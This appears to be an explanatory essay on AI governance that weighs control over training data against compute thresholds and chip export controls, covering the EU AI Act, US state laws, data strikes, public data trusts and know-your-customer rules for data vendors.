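# Control over training data as a lever for governing frontier AI, compared with compute thresholds

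## Compute, data and what a compute threshold does

Frontier AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They write software, answer questions and carry out long pieces of research on request. Governments that want some control over how companies develop these models have mostly based their rules on compute, the processing power that specialised chips supply. These rules do something narrower than the word "lever" suggests. Training a model also takes very large amounts of data, and some researchers and rights holders argue that control over data could serve some of the same purposes. Whether it could depends on what goes into a model and what the compute rules do.

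### What goes into a model

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes data, algorithms and compute as the three technical inputs to AI. Data is the raw material. Algorithms are the instructions for processing it, from the layout of the model to the method of training, and compute carries out those instructions. Skilled people also matter. Researchers with roughly the same data and compute as their predecessors developed the Transformer, the design underlying today's language models.

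An untrained model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, set more or less at random. In pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, a program feeds the model text in small units called tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. The model predicts the next token, and the program adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts, programming languages and a fair amount of reasoning. Pre-training therefore requires a very large amount of text, much of it from the public internet, and thousands of specialised chips working together in a data centre.

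In post-training, developers make the model useful by training it further on example answers, people's ratings of competing answers, and tasks that a program can check, such as maths problems with known solutions. Training by rewarding successful attempts is called reinforcement learning. The human-made data at this stage is small in volume but expensive per item. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate of $5 billion for the data-labelling market in 2023.

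Older sources understate how much compute post-training now takes. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, put it at far less than pre-training, which was fair for the models of the time. Since then, reinforcement learning has come to use a lot of compute. The model has to generate many attempts at each task, often long ones, which are then rewarded and used as training data. Developers can therefore use compute to produce some of the training data for this stage, so withholding text from them would not cut off their whole supply.

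### Counting training compute

For the pre-training of a language model, a simple approximation gives the total:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is training compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Chip makers quote FLOP per second, which is a speed, whereas C is a total. N is the number of parameters or, in models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the number used per token. D is the number of tokens the model processes, so a text processed twice counts twice.

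The 6 comes from two steps. Making a prediction takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, which is 2 FLOP. Working out how each parameter contributed to the error, and so which way to adjust it, takes about twice as much computation, or 4 FLOP. The formula leaves out some smaller computations, and it fits reinforcement learning badly because generating an attempt and learning from it are separate computations.

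One method in the European Commission's guidelines (2025) estimates training compute by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, then by six. The guidelines' example, which PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* repeats, is a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. A second method uses the number of chips, how long they ran and how fast. In the example for that method, a model with one billion parameters took 370,000 hours of chip time, or 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Under the first method, the same model would need about 108 trillion tokens to reach that total, an implausible amount of text for such a small model. Presumably the chip-hours covered more than a plain run over text. The two methods can give very different results, which is awkward because legal duties depend on the estimate.

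This number already depends on the quantity of training data. A model with 200 billion parameters reaches 10^25 FLOP at about 8.3 trillion tokens, and a model twice the size reaches it with half as many. But the formula doesn't account for what the tokens contain, and much of the case for data rules starts from that fact. For example, a trillion tokens of recipes add as much to C as a trillion tokens of virology papers.

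Lawmakers use training compute as a threshold because it tracks ability reasonably well. As compute, parameters and data increase together, a model's prediction error falls fairly smoothly, though its practical abilities improve less predictably. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024, while better algorithms contributed the equivalent of a doubling of compute every nine months. More and more models therefore cross a fixed threshold, and those below it become more capable. The paper recommends treating a threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny" and building in a way to update it.

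### The thresholds in force

The first compute threshold was in an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump later revoked. The two that matter now are 10^25 FLOP in the European Union and 10^26 FLOP in American state law. At the growth rate just given, the tenfold gap between them is about a year and a half of growth.

The EU's AI Act reserves its strictest duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities. A model is presumed to have them if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, though the provider may contest this, according to DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The total includes compute used for pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training data that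 a model or program produces). A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold or of expecting it to do so, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. It must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* also gives a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, combined with the ability to generate language, images or video, as a guide to whether a model counts as general-purpose. According to Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*, providers of models that qualify must keep technical documentation, comply with EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. A compute threshold in Europe therefore already helps determine which providers have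 duties about data.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that came into force in July 2026, postponed many of the Act's other rules but, as the National Law Review noted, left the duties on general-purpose models on their original timetable. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has had the power to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections, impose fines and have a model withdrawn, as 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Measurement of compute remains a weak point. An open letter in November 2026, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), pointed out that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute.

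California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a foundation model as one "trained on a broad data set", general in its output and adaptable to many tasks. That phrase is the definition's only mention of data, and the statute sets no measure of breadth.

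Crossing 10^26 by itself brings fairly light duties. The developer must publish a basic transparency report with each new model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and make no materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before have heavier duties. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds.

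New York's law closely follows California's. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature first passed it in 2025, covered developers that had spent over $100 million on training compute (Hunton, *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, 2025). The amended text keeps the 10^26 figure but replaces the spending test with California's revenue test (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and large developers must register by then through a portal the state opened on 10 November 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

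On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the third state with such a law and the first to require a yearly outside audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audit requirement starts in 2028.

As of 4 November 2026, no federal statute set general rules for private AI systems, according to *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (張, 2026). Two drafts in Congress could displace the state thresholds. A House proposal from June would suspend state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A September draft in the Senate would also override state law, but it would let the federal government stop the release of unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

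California's legislators seem to have expected their compute threshold to become outdated. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions. It has to consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover it, how complicated the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The same questions are useful for assessing a rule based on data.

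### Two meanings of "lever"

These laws use a compute threshold as a measurable trigger that decides whom a rule covers. A company that crosses 10^26 FLOP keeps its chips and its model, but it must file paperwork and answer to a regulator. New York goes a little further than California, since a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. Even there, the state enforces the rule through legal penalties and does not cut off the developer's compute.

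Chip export controls cut off access to compute by using a chokepoint, a place in a supply chain where someone can deny an input that others cannot easily replace. A few firms dominate the design of AI chips, their manufacture, and the machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. A government with authority over one of those firms can forbid sales to a given country or buyer, leaving the buyer with no good alternative. The control takes effect before any training starts and does not depend on the buyer's honesty.

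Some proposals would restrict compute itself, rather than only use it to decide what a law covers. StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a follow-up bill that could limit the computing resources AI companies use. Enforcing a legal cap of that kind would still require inspectors or control over chips.

Data could in principle serve as a trigger or a chokepoint, but a chokepoint has stricter requirements. For a trigger, a regulator needs some way to find out what a developer trained on. For a chokepoint, the data's holder must be able to refuse access, the refusal must keep the developer from getting the data, and the developer must have no adequate substitute. A single leaked copy can defeat a chokepoint but not a trigger, because a duty to report the use of a dataset applies however the developer obtained it. People arguing about "controlling data"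 often mistake evidence against one of these uses for evidence against the other.

### Where training data comes from

Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024) map the data supply chain in *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*. It begins with producers, who include journalists, video makers, academics, businesses with websites and anyone who posts on social media. Aggregators such as Google, Meta and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, gather that material in bulk. Vendors sell or license data. Getty Images and Shutterstock license pictures, while Scale AI and Surge AI supply specialised data and the kind of human labelling used in post-training. The chain ends with developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which clean and filter much of the data in-house. Several firms hold more than one of these positions. Google, for example, collects data on a huge scale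 and trains frontier models on it, so a rule that made outside data scarcer would constrain its rivals more. The data supply chain also has the most participants at its source, which is where the chip supply chain has the fewest.

### Four positions

Those who prefer to govern compute argue that chips can be detected, measured and withheld, that their supply chain is concentrated, and that data is harder to govern in each respect. Others want the people and institutions that produce general training data to bargain collectively over access, so that developers would need their agreement to keep scaling. A narrower proposal would restrict only hazardous data, such as material that helps with biological weapons. It has a partial precedent in Biden's executive order, which set a lower compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Opponents of restricting training data argue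 that controls would burden research and competition, and that the law should deal with what models do.

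## The case that compute is the better lever

Researchers who prefer to govern compute accept that data matters to a model too. Their argument is about which input a government could watch and restrict in practice. Sastry and colleagues gave the fullest version of it in 2024, rating the inputs to AI on four properties:

- **Detectability:** how easily an outsider can notice that someone is using the input.
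- **Excludability:** how far its holder can keep other people from using it.
- **Quantifiability:** how objectively someone can measure the amount.
- **Supply-chain concentration:** how few suppliers control the steps that lead to it.

| Input | Detectability | Excludability | Quantifiability | Supply-chain concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
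| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

Compute scores high on every criterion because chips are physical objects. A cluster of 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, and a large data centre can cost billions of dollars and needs permits and a power supply. Whoever holds a chip can disconnect it, and while one customer is using it, another can't. Inspectors can count chips and look up their speed. Supply is also concentrated. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre AI chips above 90%, and ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits.

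Compute is only partly detectable. A satellite image can reveal a data centre but not what its chips are computing. Finding that out requires the data centre's owner to monitor customers and report on them, which raises privacy problems that Sastry and colleagues acknowledge.

### Why data scores lower

Sastry and colleagues justify only data's excludability score at length. On the other scores, they note that data is intangible, easy to share and non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else, and the reasons for those scores are easy to infer.

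Training data is hard to detect because it takes up little space. Fifteen trillion tokens of plain text come to roughly 60 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives. Copying them requires no construction and no noticeable amount of power.

Data's medium score for excludability covers two very different situations. The holder of an unpublished dataset can refuse to share it. Once a dataset is on a public website, anyone can download and reshare it at almost no cost, and taking down the original doesn't remove the copies. Sastry and colleagues call this the "copy problem", a term they take from earlier work. Copyright, contracts and criminal law can then restrict access only imperfectly, especially across borders. They also raise the concern that such rules hold back law-abiding developers but not foreign or law-breaking ones. Because much pre-training text comes from the public web, a medium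 score looks too high for general training data, though it looks too low for a laboratory's unpublished results.

Training data is moderately quantifiable. Anyone who has the files can count the tokens, but the count doesn't show what the text contains. This is a problem for rules that target one kind of data. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out that a regulator would struggle to verify how much biological sequence data was used to train a model, and to decide how much of it in a mixed dataset should bring the model under the rule.

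Data's low concentration score is more accurate for its many producers than for the few aggregators and labelling firms in the middle of the supply chain.

### Why regulate an input at all

Sastry and colleagues expect governments to regulate how people use finished models, but think such rules inadequate for the most severe risks. Running one copy of a model takes far less compute than training it, so nobody can reliably find every copy. Thieves may also steal a model that its developer never released, and a model could cause harm while only its developer's staff are using it. Training a frontier model, by contrast, still takes a large and conspicuous facility.

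A single scheme can also use compute both to trigger oversight and to enforce it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes making access to the latest chips conditional on joining a regime of oversight for large training runs. Few companies can carry out such runs, and each does so only once or twice a year, so the burden on the rest of the industry would be small. A developer that refused would lose its supply of chips, a much stronger sanction than a fine. This seems to be the strongest part of the case for compute, because a similar sanction would be hard to impose with general data. A developer that already has a copy of the public web would lose little by refusing a data regulator's terms.

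### Tokens as a threshold

Perhaps data could at least replace compute as the trigger, with a threshold in tokens instead of FLOP. The arithmetic is discouraging. A rule of thumb from 2022 holds that a training budget goes furthest at about 20 tokens per parameter, or N = D/20. Putting that into C ≈ 6 × N × D gives:

C ≈ 0.3 × D², so D ≈ √(C / 0.3)

At 10^25 FLOP, a compute-optimal training run uses about 5.8 trillion tokens for a model of about 290 billion parameters. At 10^26 FLOP, it uses about 18 trillion tokens for about 910 billion parameters. Ten times the compute needs only about three times the data, because the model also grows about threefold. A large difference in compute therefore corresponds to a much smaller difference in tokens, and disputes over how to count tokens could easily outweigh that difference. For example, a developer that trains on the same text three times has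 either tripled its tokens or not increased them at all, depending on the counting rule.

Developers don't always keep to the ratio. Small models are cheap to run, so it is often worth training them on far more text than the ratio suggests. Meta's Llama 3 models of 2024, for example, included versions with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters, each trained on about 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 7 × 10^23 FLOP for the small one. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) puts the large one at about 3.8 × 10^25, roughly fifty times as much. Any token threshold low enough to catch the large model would also have caught the small one, which used less than a tenth of the EU's compute threshold and can run on a good laptop.

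The EU's AI Act nevertheless includes data among its criteria for identifying risky models. Under Article 51, as reprinted by Prighter, the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk without relying on the compute presumption, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the quality or size of the dataset, parameters, compute, benchmark results and number of users.

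It is more sensible to consider the number of training tokens alongside other facts about a model than to use it as a cut-off. An official who also knows the model's size and performance can interpret a figure like fifteen trillion tokens. But it is unclear how much weight data will get. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal Commission note gave priority to reviewing the compute threshold and set aside work on the criteria for systemic risk.

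### The weakening of compute thresholds

The main objection to governing AI through compute is that training compute predicts a model's abilities less well than it used to, which weakens the case for thresholds more than the case for controlling chips. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute when EU legislators drafted the AI Act. In a 2025 article with policy writers from Google DeepMind, the group described three ways the relationship between training compute and abilities was breaking down.

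Some FLOP add much more ability than others, so a simple sum of FLOP misses some large gains. OpenAI's o1 was an early "reasoning" model, which had extra reinforcement learning and worked through problems at length before answering. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI built it on GPT-4o, with extra training that used less than a tenth as much compute as GPT-4o itself. On a benchmark of hard science questions, o1 scored 77%, up from GPT-4o's 48%. OpenAI hadn't confirmed the details, but DeepSeek's R1-Zero shows the same pattern. Its score on a mathematics competition went from 10% to 71% after reinforcement learning that used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

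Developers also spend compute on things the usual count leaves out. They train reward models, which score another model's attempts during reinforcement learning. They also use large models to teach smaller ones (distillation) and to write training data. Biden's executive order left out the compute for synthetic data, and even the EU's count, which includes it, fits some practices badly. For example, the developers of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, had models generate whole practice environments, with tools, tasks and grading rubrics.

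The third is that ability depends on what happens after training. A model can do more if it has a web browser and a place to run code, or if it spends longer on each answer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers straight away might take only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or makes many attempts. All three threshold regimes in the paper's survey ignore the compute a model uses when it answers.

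Better algorithms also make compute thresholds less reliable. The computer scientist Sara Hooker called hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted" for similar reasons in a 2024 critique quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). According to *The Closing Window* (2026), thresholds work only if training advanced models requires large, monitored clusters and the models developers can train below the threshold aren't dangerous. Distributed training, which splits one run across many smaller sites, threatens the first condition, and algorithmic progress threatens the second.

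Compute thresholds also cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 would exceed 10^26. A regulator could end up tracking many unremarkable models and still miss a dangerous one below the threshold.

### The defenders' reply

Erben and colleagues, who include Lennart Heim, a lead author on the 2024 paper, answered Hooker in a study for the European Commission's research centre. They concede a good deal, including that the correlation between pre-training compute and ability has weakened. They would therefore use the threshold only to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time, raising the EU's figure to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year. If a smaller model turns out to be dangerous, the Commission can use its power of designation.

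This is a reasonable position, but it means the threshold no longer indicates a fixed level of danger, only that a model is near the frontier. The Commission also can't designate a dangerous small model until someone notices it, and identifying dangerous models is much of what people hoped a threshold would do.

Their reply on measurement is stronger. They propose that developers estimate compute both from the hardware and from the model's size and data. Across 23 models, the two estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, which matters little when thresholds are a factor of ten apart. But comparing the estimates wouldn't expose a developer that falsified both. Cloud companies' records could, but Erben and colleagues note that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need help from other governments or have to enforce its law abroad.

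Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that lawmakers could count the compute used for reinforcement learning, as California already does, or even the compute used to run a model. It also argues that a company would be unlikely to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it, because the company would have a good chance of getting caught.

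The two sides now disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) advises against using compute alone but says it may work best as an "initial filter". In September 2026, Ansari argued for rules on how developers and users run models, but still called training thresholds necessary and a useful pre-screen. Epoch AI expects the most advanced abilities to keep appearing where developers spend the most compute.

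The EU has been slow to adjust its compute threshold. France and Germany pressed for a higher one to ease the burden on their own firms (Bertuzzi, 2025), and Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the 2024 paper, also supported a revision. In April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to a change, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI Act* (2026). Ansari's survey five months later still gives 10^25 as the figure in force.

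### What weaker thresholds mean for data

None of this is a reason to prefer a token threshold. Like pre-training compute, the number of pre-training tokens doesn't reflect the gains from reinforcement learning, tools and longer reasoning, and it is worse at distinguishing large models from small ones.

An experiment described by Erben and colleagues strengthens the case for looking at what the data contains. A model with only 1.3 billion parameters improved from 45% to 68% on a set of school mathematics problems after researchers trained it further on high-quality synthetic examples, using about 2% as much compute as the original training. Without well-chosen data, the same improvement would have required a much larger model, and it could not have been detected from a FLOP count. Erben and colleagues would deal with better data by adjusting the compute threshold, while someone more interested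 in data would want to know what the examples were. In this experiment, though, a model had generated the examples, so no outside owner could have refused to supply them.

Chip supply can also be a strong chokepoint even when a legal compute threshold is weak. When a developer moves compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning, synthetic data generation or longer reasoning at the point of use, the threshold may not count some of it, but all of it still runs on chips that a supplier can withhold. These shifts make developers more dependent on chips and, where models generate their own training material, less dependent on the people who own text. Better algorithms do weaken suppliers' control, because they reduce the number of chips a developer needs.

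## The case for collective control over general training data

Almost anyone who has written on the public web has probably contributed to a model's training data, but almost none of them could gain bargaining power by threatening to withhold their work, because a few documents make no noticeable difference to a large model. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) starts from this point. A body that controlled a large share of the data might have a lot of bargaining power. Supporters of collective control differ on what that body should be, and their aims range from paying writers to slowing down AI development. But they all rely on the claim that losing a large part of its ordinary data would hurt a developer enough to make it negotiate.

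### What happens when people withhold data

Researchers first tested this on systems that recommend films. In a "data strike", users delete or withhold their data but keep using the service. *Data Strikes* (Vincent, Hecht and Sen, 2019) simulated strikes on two public datasets, with one million and 20 million film ratings. The researchers removed the strikers' ratings, retrained the system on the rest, and measured how well it still picked out the films each person had rated highly. The strikers got a generic list based on average ratings.

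When 30% of users went on strike, the system lost 50.2% of the benefit of personalisation on the smaller dataset and 37.0% on the larger one. But on the larger dataset, most of the loss fell on the strikers, who had given up their own personalised lists. For everyone else, the benefit fell by 25.4% on the smaller dataset and only 4.2% on the larger one, probably because the remaining ratings still repeated the same patterns of taste. A strike of that size would also be hard to organise. Quartz's *Is it time for Netflix subscribers to go on strike* put 30% of Netflix's subscribers at about 55 million people.

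The 4.2% figure is the most relevant to language models, because a general-purpose model can answer a person's question without that person's history. A strike would therefore have to work by making the model worse for everyone, and the model's training data is far larger than any set of film ratings. *Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2020) explains that small strikes fail because each extra piece of data usually improves a system less than the one before, so a small strike undoes only the least valuable improvements. It also points out that deleting data achieves little if the company keeps a model already trained on that data.

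They discuss two other tactics. Users can "poison" a dataset with misleading contributions, and in some experiments altering less than 1% of the training data changed a system's behaviour. However, poisoning may be illegal, and if the company finds and deletes the bad data, the effect is the same as a strike. Users can also give their data to a competitor, and about 20% of a system's users could bring that competitor to around 80% of the best achievable performance. That may be good for competition, but it produces another capable developer, which makes it an odd way to restrain AI development.

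Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) ran the nearest test on language models in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. One model had the full dataset. For another, they left out every site that was turning away AI crawlers in January 2025, which removed 8% of the tokens. For a third, they also left out 1,158 news publishers, which removed roughly another 4%. The average scores on ten tests of general knowledge were 42.5%, 42.8% and 42.6%. Removing the news publishers made almost no difference, and Fan and colleagues think this is because other sites republish the articles or report the same facts.

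These models were very small by frontier standards. They scored about 20% on a five-option test of common sense, the same as guessing, so that test couldn't have detected any loss. In separate runs, leaving out the major medical publishers did lower performance on biomedical questions. Similarly, when half of the women in the film simulations went on strike, recommendations worsened about four times as much for the other women as for everyone else. A small group with specialised data may therefore have more leverage than a much larger group with ordinary data.

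Some fan fiction writers have already taken public stories offline, as *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026) mentions. Larger data strikes would face free-riding, because people who keep contributing data would benefit from any concession as much as the strikers. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) lists free-riding among the classic problems of collective action. More recent proposals therefore rely on institutions instead of spontaneous protest. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026), for example, proposes assemblies that would decide on consent for a whole group.

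The most developed proposal of this kind is in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025). Journalists, researchers, artists and online communities would pool their data in joint ventures, and trusted representatives would negotiate with AI companies. Besides payment, the terms could include limits on how a company uses the resulting model and duties to report. Members would also have to stop developers from getting the same material without negotiating, which would be hard for people who publish on the open web.

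Competition law may be a more basic obstacle. Independent sellers who agree on terms can look like a cartel, so Vincent, Prewitt and Li want the authorities to declare such ventures lawful. Researchers are developing ways to measure how much a dataset contributes to a model. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that reliable valuations would make bargaining easier but wouldn't fix the imbalance of power.

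### A public data trust

A government could avoid some of these problems by creating the collective itself. Chan and colleagues propose that a country with a lot of AI development, such as the United States or Britain, set up a national public trust, whose trustees would manage training data for the public and have to act in the public's interests. The trust would deal mainly with commercial developers of general-purpose models.

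The trust would first gather data by continually scraping the web, perhaps starting from Common Crawl. It would document what it collected and keep hazardous material apart from the main dataset. Users of platforms that forbid scraping could opt in. Chan and colleagues also want the trust to have the private data that companies such as Google and Meta hold about their users. Users would choose to transfer this data, or the government would order the companies to hand it over. Workers who rate models' answers or write examples for them could also place their ratings and examples in the trust.

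Developers would then need a reason to use the trust instead of scraping the web themselves. Chan and colleagues consider an outright ban on scraping infeasible, partly because archives and researchers depend on it. They suggest a law requiring companies to get the trust's authorisation before training commercial models on scraped data. Alternatively, a voluntary scheme could certify compliant companies, much as Fair Trade does for coffee. The trust might also attract developers by offering well-documented data, lower legal risk and licences for material they couldn't otherwise use safely.

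A developer that joined would promise to train only on the trust's data, and the trust would check this using records of the training run and signatures hidden in the data. The developer would get access in return for a negotiated share of the model's revenue. That money would go into funds for artists and other contributors, as some of the money from a Canadian levy on cassettes and CDs already does.

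The trust could also set conditions on conduct, such as regular audits and "structured access", which means that people use the model through a controlled service that might, for example, limit how much they can generate. Chan and colleagues propose these conditions mainly to stop models from filling the web with false or low-quality text. A trust could presumably also ask for tests of dangerous abilities, if it had the power to enforce them.

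Chan and colleagues admit several weaknesses in their proposal. Setting up a body with these powers would take a lot of political will. Developers would have strong financial reasons to lobby the government or corrupt trustees. The government might also press the trust, for instance, to release private data for an intelligence agency's model or to remove embarrassing facts from the training data. Their proposal would give the trust independence like that of a central bank and fund it partly from developers' payments. Chan and colleagues also warn that the trust would lose bargaining power as models get better at producing training data, so they advise creating it early. Developers now generate much more of their own post-training data than they did in 2023, so some of that power has probably gone.

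A more basic problem is that the largest developers already have their own copies of the web, so without the authorisation law they could refuse the trust's terms. With the law, the power comes from the legal requirement, and using scraped data only triggers it. A government could attach the same audits to a compute threshold without scraping the web.

The trust would have more leverage over private user data and human feedback, because developers can't download them. Ordering Google and Meta to hand over user data would help the trust bargain with their competitors, but Google and Meta also train models, and those models would keep what they had already learned from the data.

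### Scarcity and control points

Hausenloy and colleagues are more concerned with catastrophic risk than with payment. They use the term "frontier data governance" for rules and practices that monitor and control data throughout a frontier model's development to reduce its risks. Much of their case is about dangerous material, but part of it is about ordinary data. They cite forecasts that growing training runs could use up the supply of good public text between 2026 and 2032. They conclude that this scarcity creates "natural control points" and that governments could control access to data to keep AI from advancing faster than society can manage.

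This seems too optimistic. Hausenloy and colleagues say that data needs grow roughly in proportion to compute, but under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter they grow much more slowly, so a shortage would hold developers back less than the paper suggests. Scarcity also doesn't give anyone control over text that developers have already copied. It mainly makes unpublished and newly produced data more valuable, so a government that wanted leverage would have to get it from those kinds of data. Hausenloy and colleagues themselves say that synthetic data, which a developer could produce in secret, casts doubt on data as a lasting lever.

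They recommend five measures in three phases:

1. Publishers of sensitive material would plant canary tokens, unique strings that help to reveal unauthorised use in training.
2. Large developers and data vendors would have to report their datasets to an auditor, and vendors would have to verify who their customers are.
3. If necessary, developers would have to filter harmful material out of their training data. Developers and vendors would also have to protect datasets, and the programs that generate synthetic data, about as carefully as developers protect model weights.

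None of these measures limits how much ordinary data a developer can obtain, so the package wouldn't slow scaling much even if the scarcity argument were right. For general data, it would mainly provide information. A government would learn from the reports what the largest developers train on, and the customer checks might reveal developers it hadn't known about.

### Know-your-customer duties for data vendors

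Know-your-customer rules come from finance, where they help prevent fraud and money laundering. Hausenloy and colleagues propose a version for data vendors, who would collect a customer's identifying details, confirm them through an independent source and record each transaction. Regulators would decide what amounts or types of data trigger these checks, and vendors would disclose to the government the customers whose purchases met those criteria. At present, a developer can buy very large datasets in private deals that regulators cannot trace. The checks would cost vendors money, though a common government standard could reduce the expense.

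By 2026 such a rule would cover a large business in expert-written data. Lawyers, doctors and programmers write difficult questions, model answers and detailed marking schemes, or judge a model's attempts. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) gives one example of what these experts are paid. Vendors also sell training environments, which are simulated software or workplaces where a model practises tasks and gets a score.

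The best-known American vendors are Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Handshake AI. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) reported that Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026. In July, Mercor announced that it was buying Deeptune, which designs training environments. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) puts Surge AI's 2024 revenue at about $1.2 billion and says Scale AI was worth more than $29 billion when Meta invested in it in 2025. These figures cover different years and measure different things, so they don't give market shares. Still, a regulator could probably supervise most of the large American vendors without much difficulty.

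Supervising data vendors is easier than using them as a chokepoint, because new vendors can grow very quickly. Mercor began in 2023 as a recruitment business and has since raised money at a $20 billion valuation (TrustList, *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*). Huxiu describes Chinese vendors less than a year old with valuations of $2 billion to $2.5 billion. By contrast, nobody has built a competitor to ASML that quickly. Mercor also pays about two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors, and a developer could hire many of the same experts directly.

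The vendors seem to depend on their customers more than the customers depend on any one vendor. About 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from companies that build foundation models. Meta paused its work with Mercor after a cyberattack in March and hadn't resumed it by July, which suggests that a large developer can manage without a particular vendor for months. A vendor that refused to serve a developer on safety grounds would lose a lot of money, and the developer could go to a competitor.

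Secrecy in the supply chain would make the checks harder but also more useful. ifeng's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) describes a Mercor worker whose managers referred to the buyer only as "the client". Huxiu reports that Chinese vendors pass orders through several layers of subcontractors. In its example, an order worth 5 million yuan paid 1.5 to 3 yuan per item by the end of the chain, and 95% of the data was padding. A know-your-customer duty on the main vendor would reveal the buyer, unless the buyer was acting for someone else. Identifying who produced the data would require a separate duty to keep records about subcontractors.

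The checks would also show governments how much data crosses borders. Citing Forbes, EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) says that the six largest Chinese AI labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. That figure is hard to reconcile with Huxiu's estimate that China's core budget for advanced data is at most 2 billion yuan (about $300 million), unless the two cover different kinds of spending. The trade may grow. According to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*, Mercor wants an Asian office to win clients that include Chinese developers. Before deciding whether to restrict any of these sales, officials would need to know what the vendors were selling and to whom, and transaction records would show them.

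### Stocks, flows and a single point of control

Developers keep returning for more expert data, which gives it one advantage over old web pages as a source of leverage. *How to Leverage Data as an AI Chokepoint*, by guywj, explains why this matters for countries that want to trade data for access to frontier models. The same reasoning applies to trading data for safety conditions.

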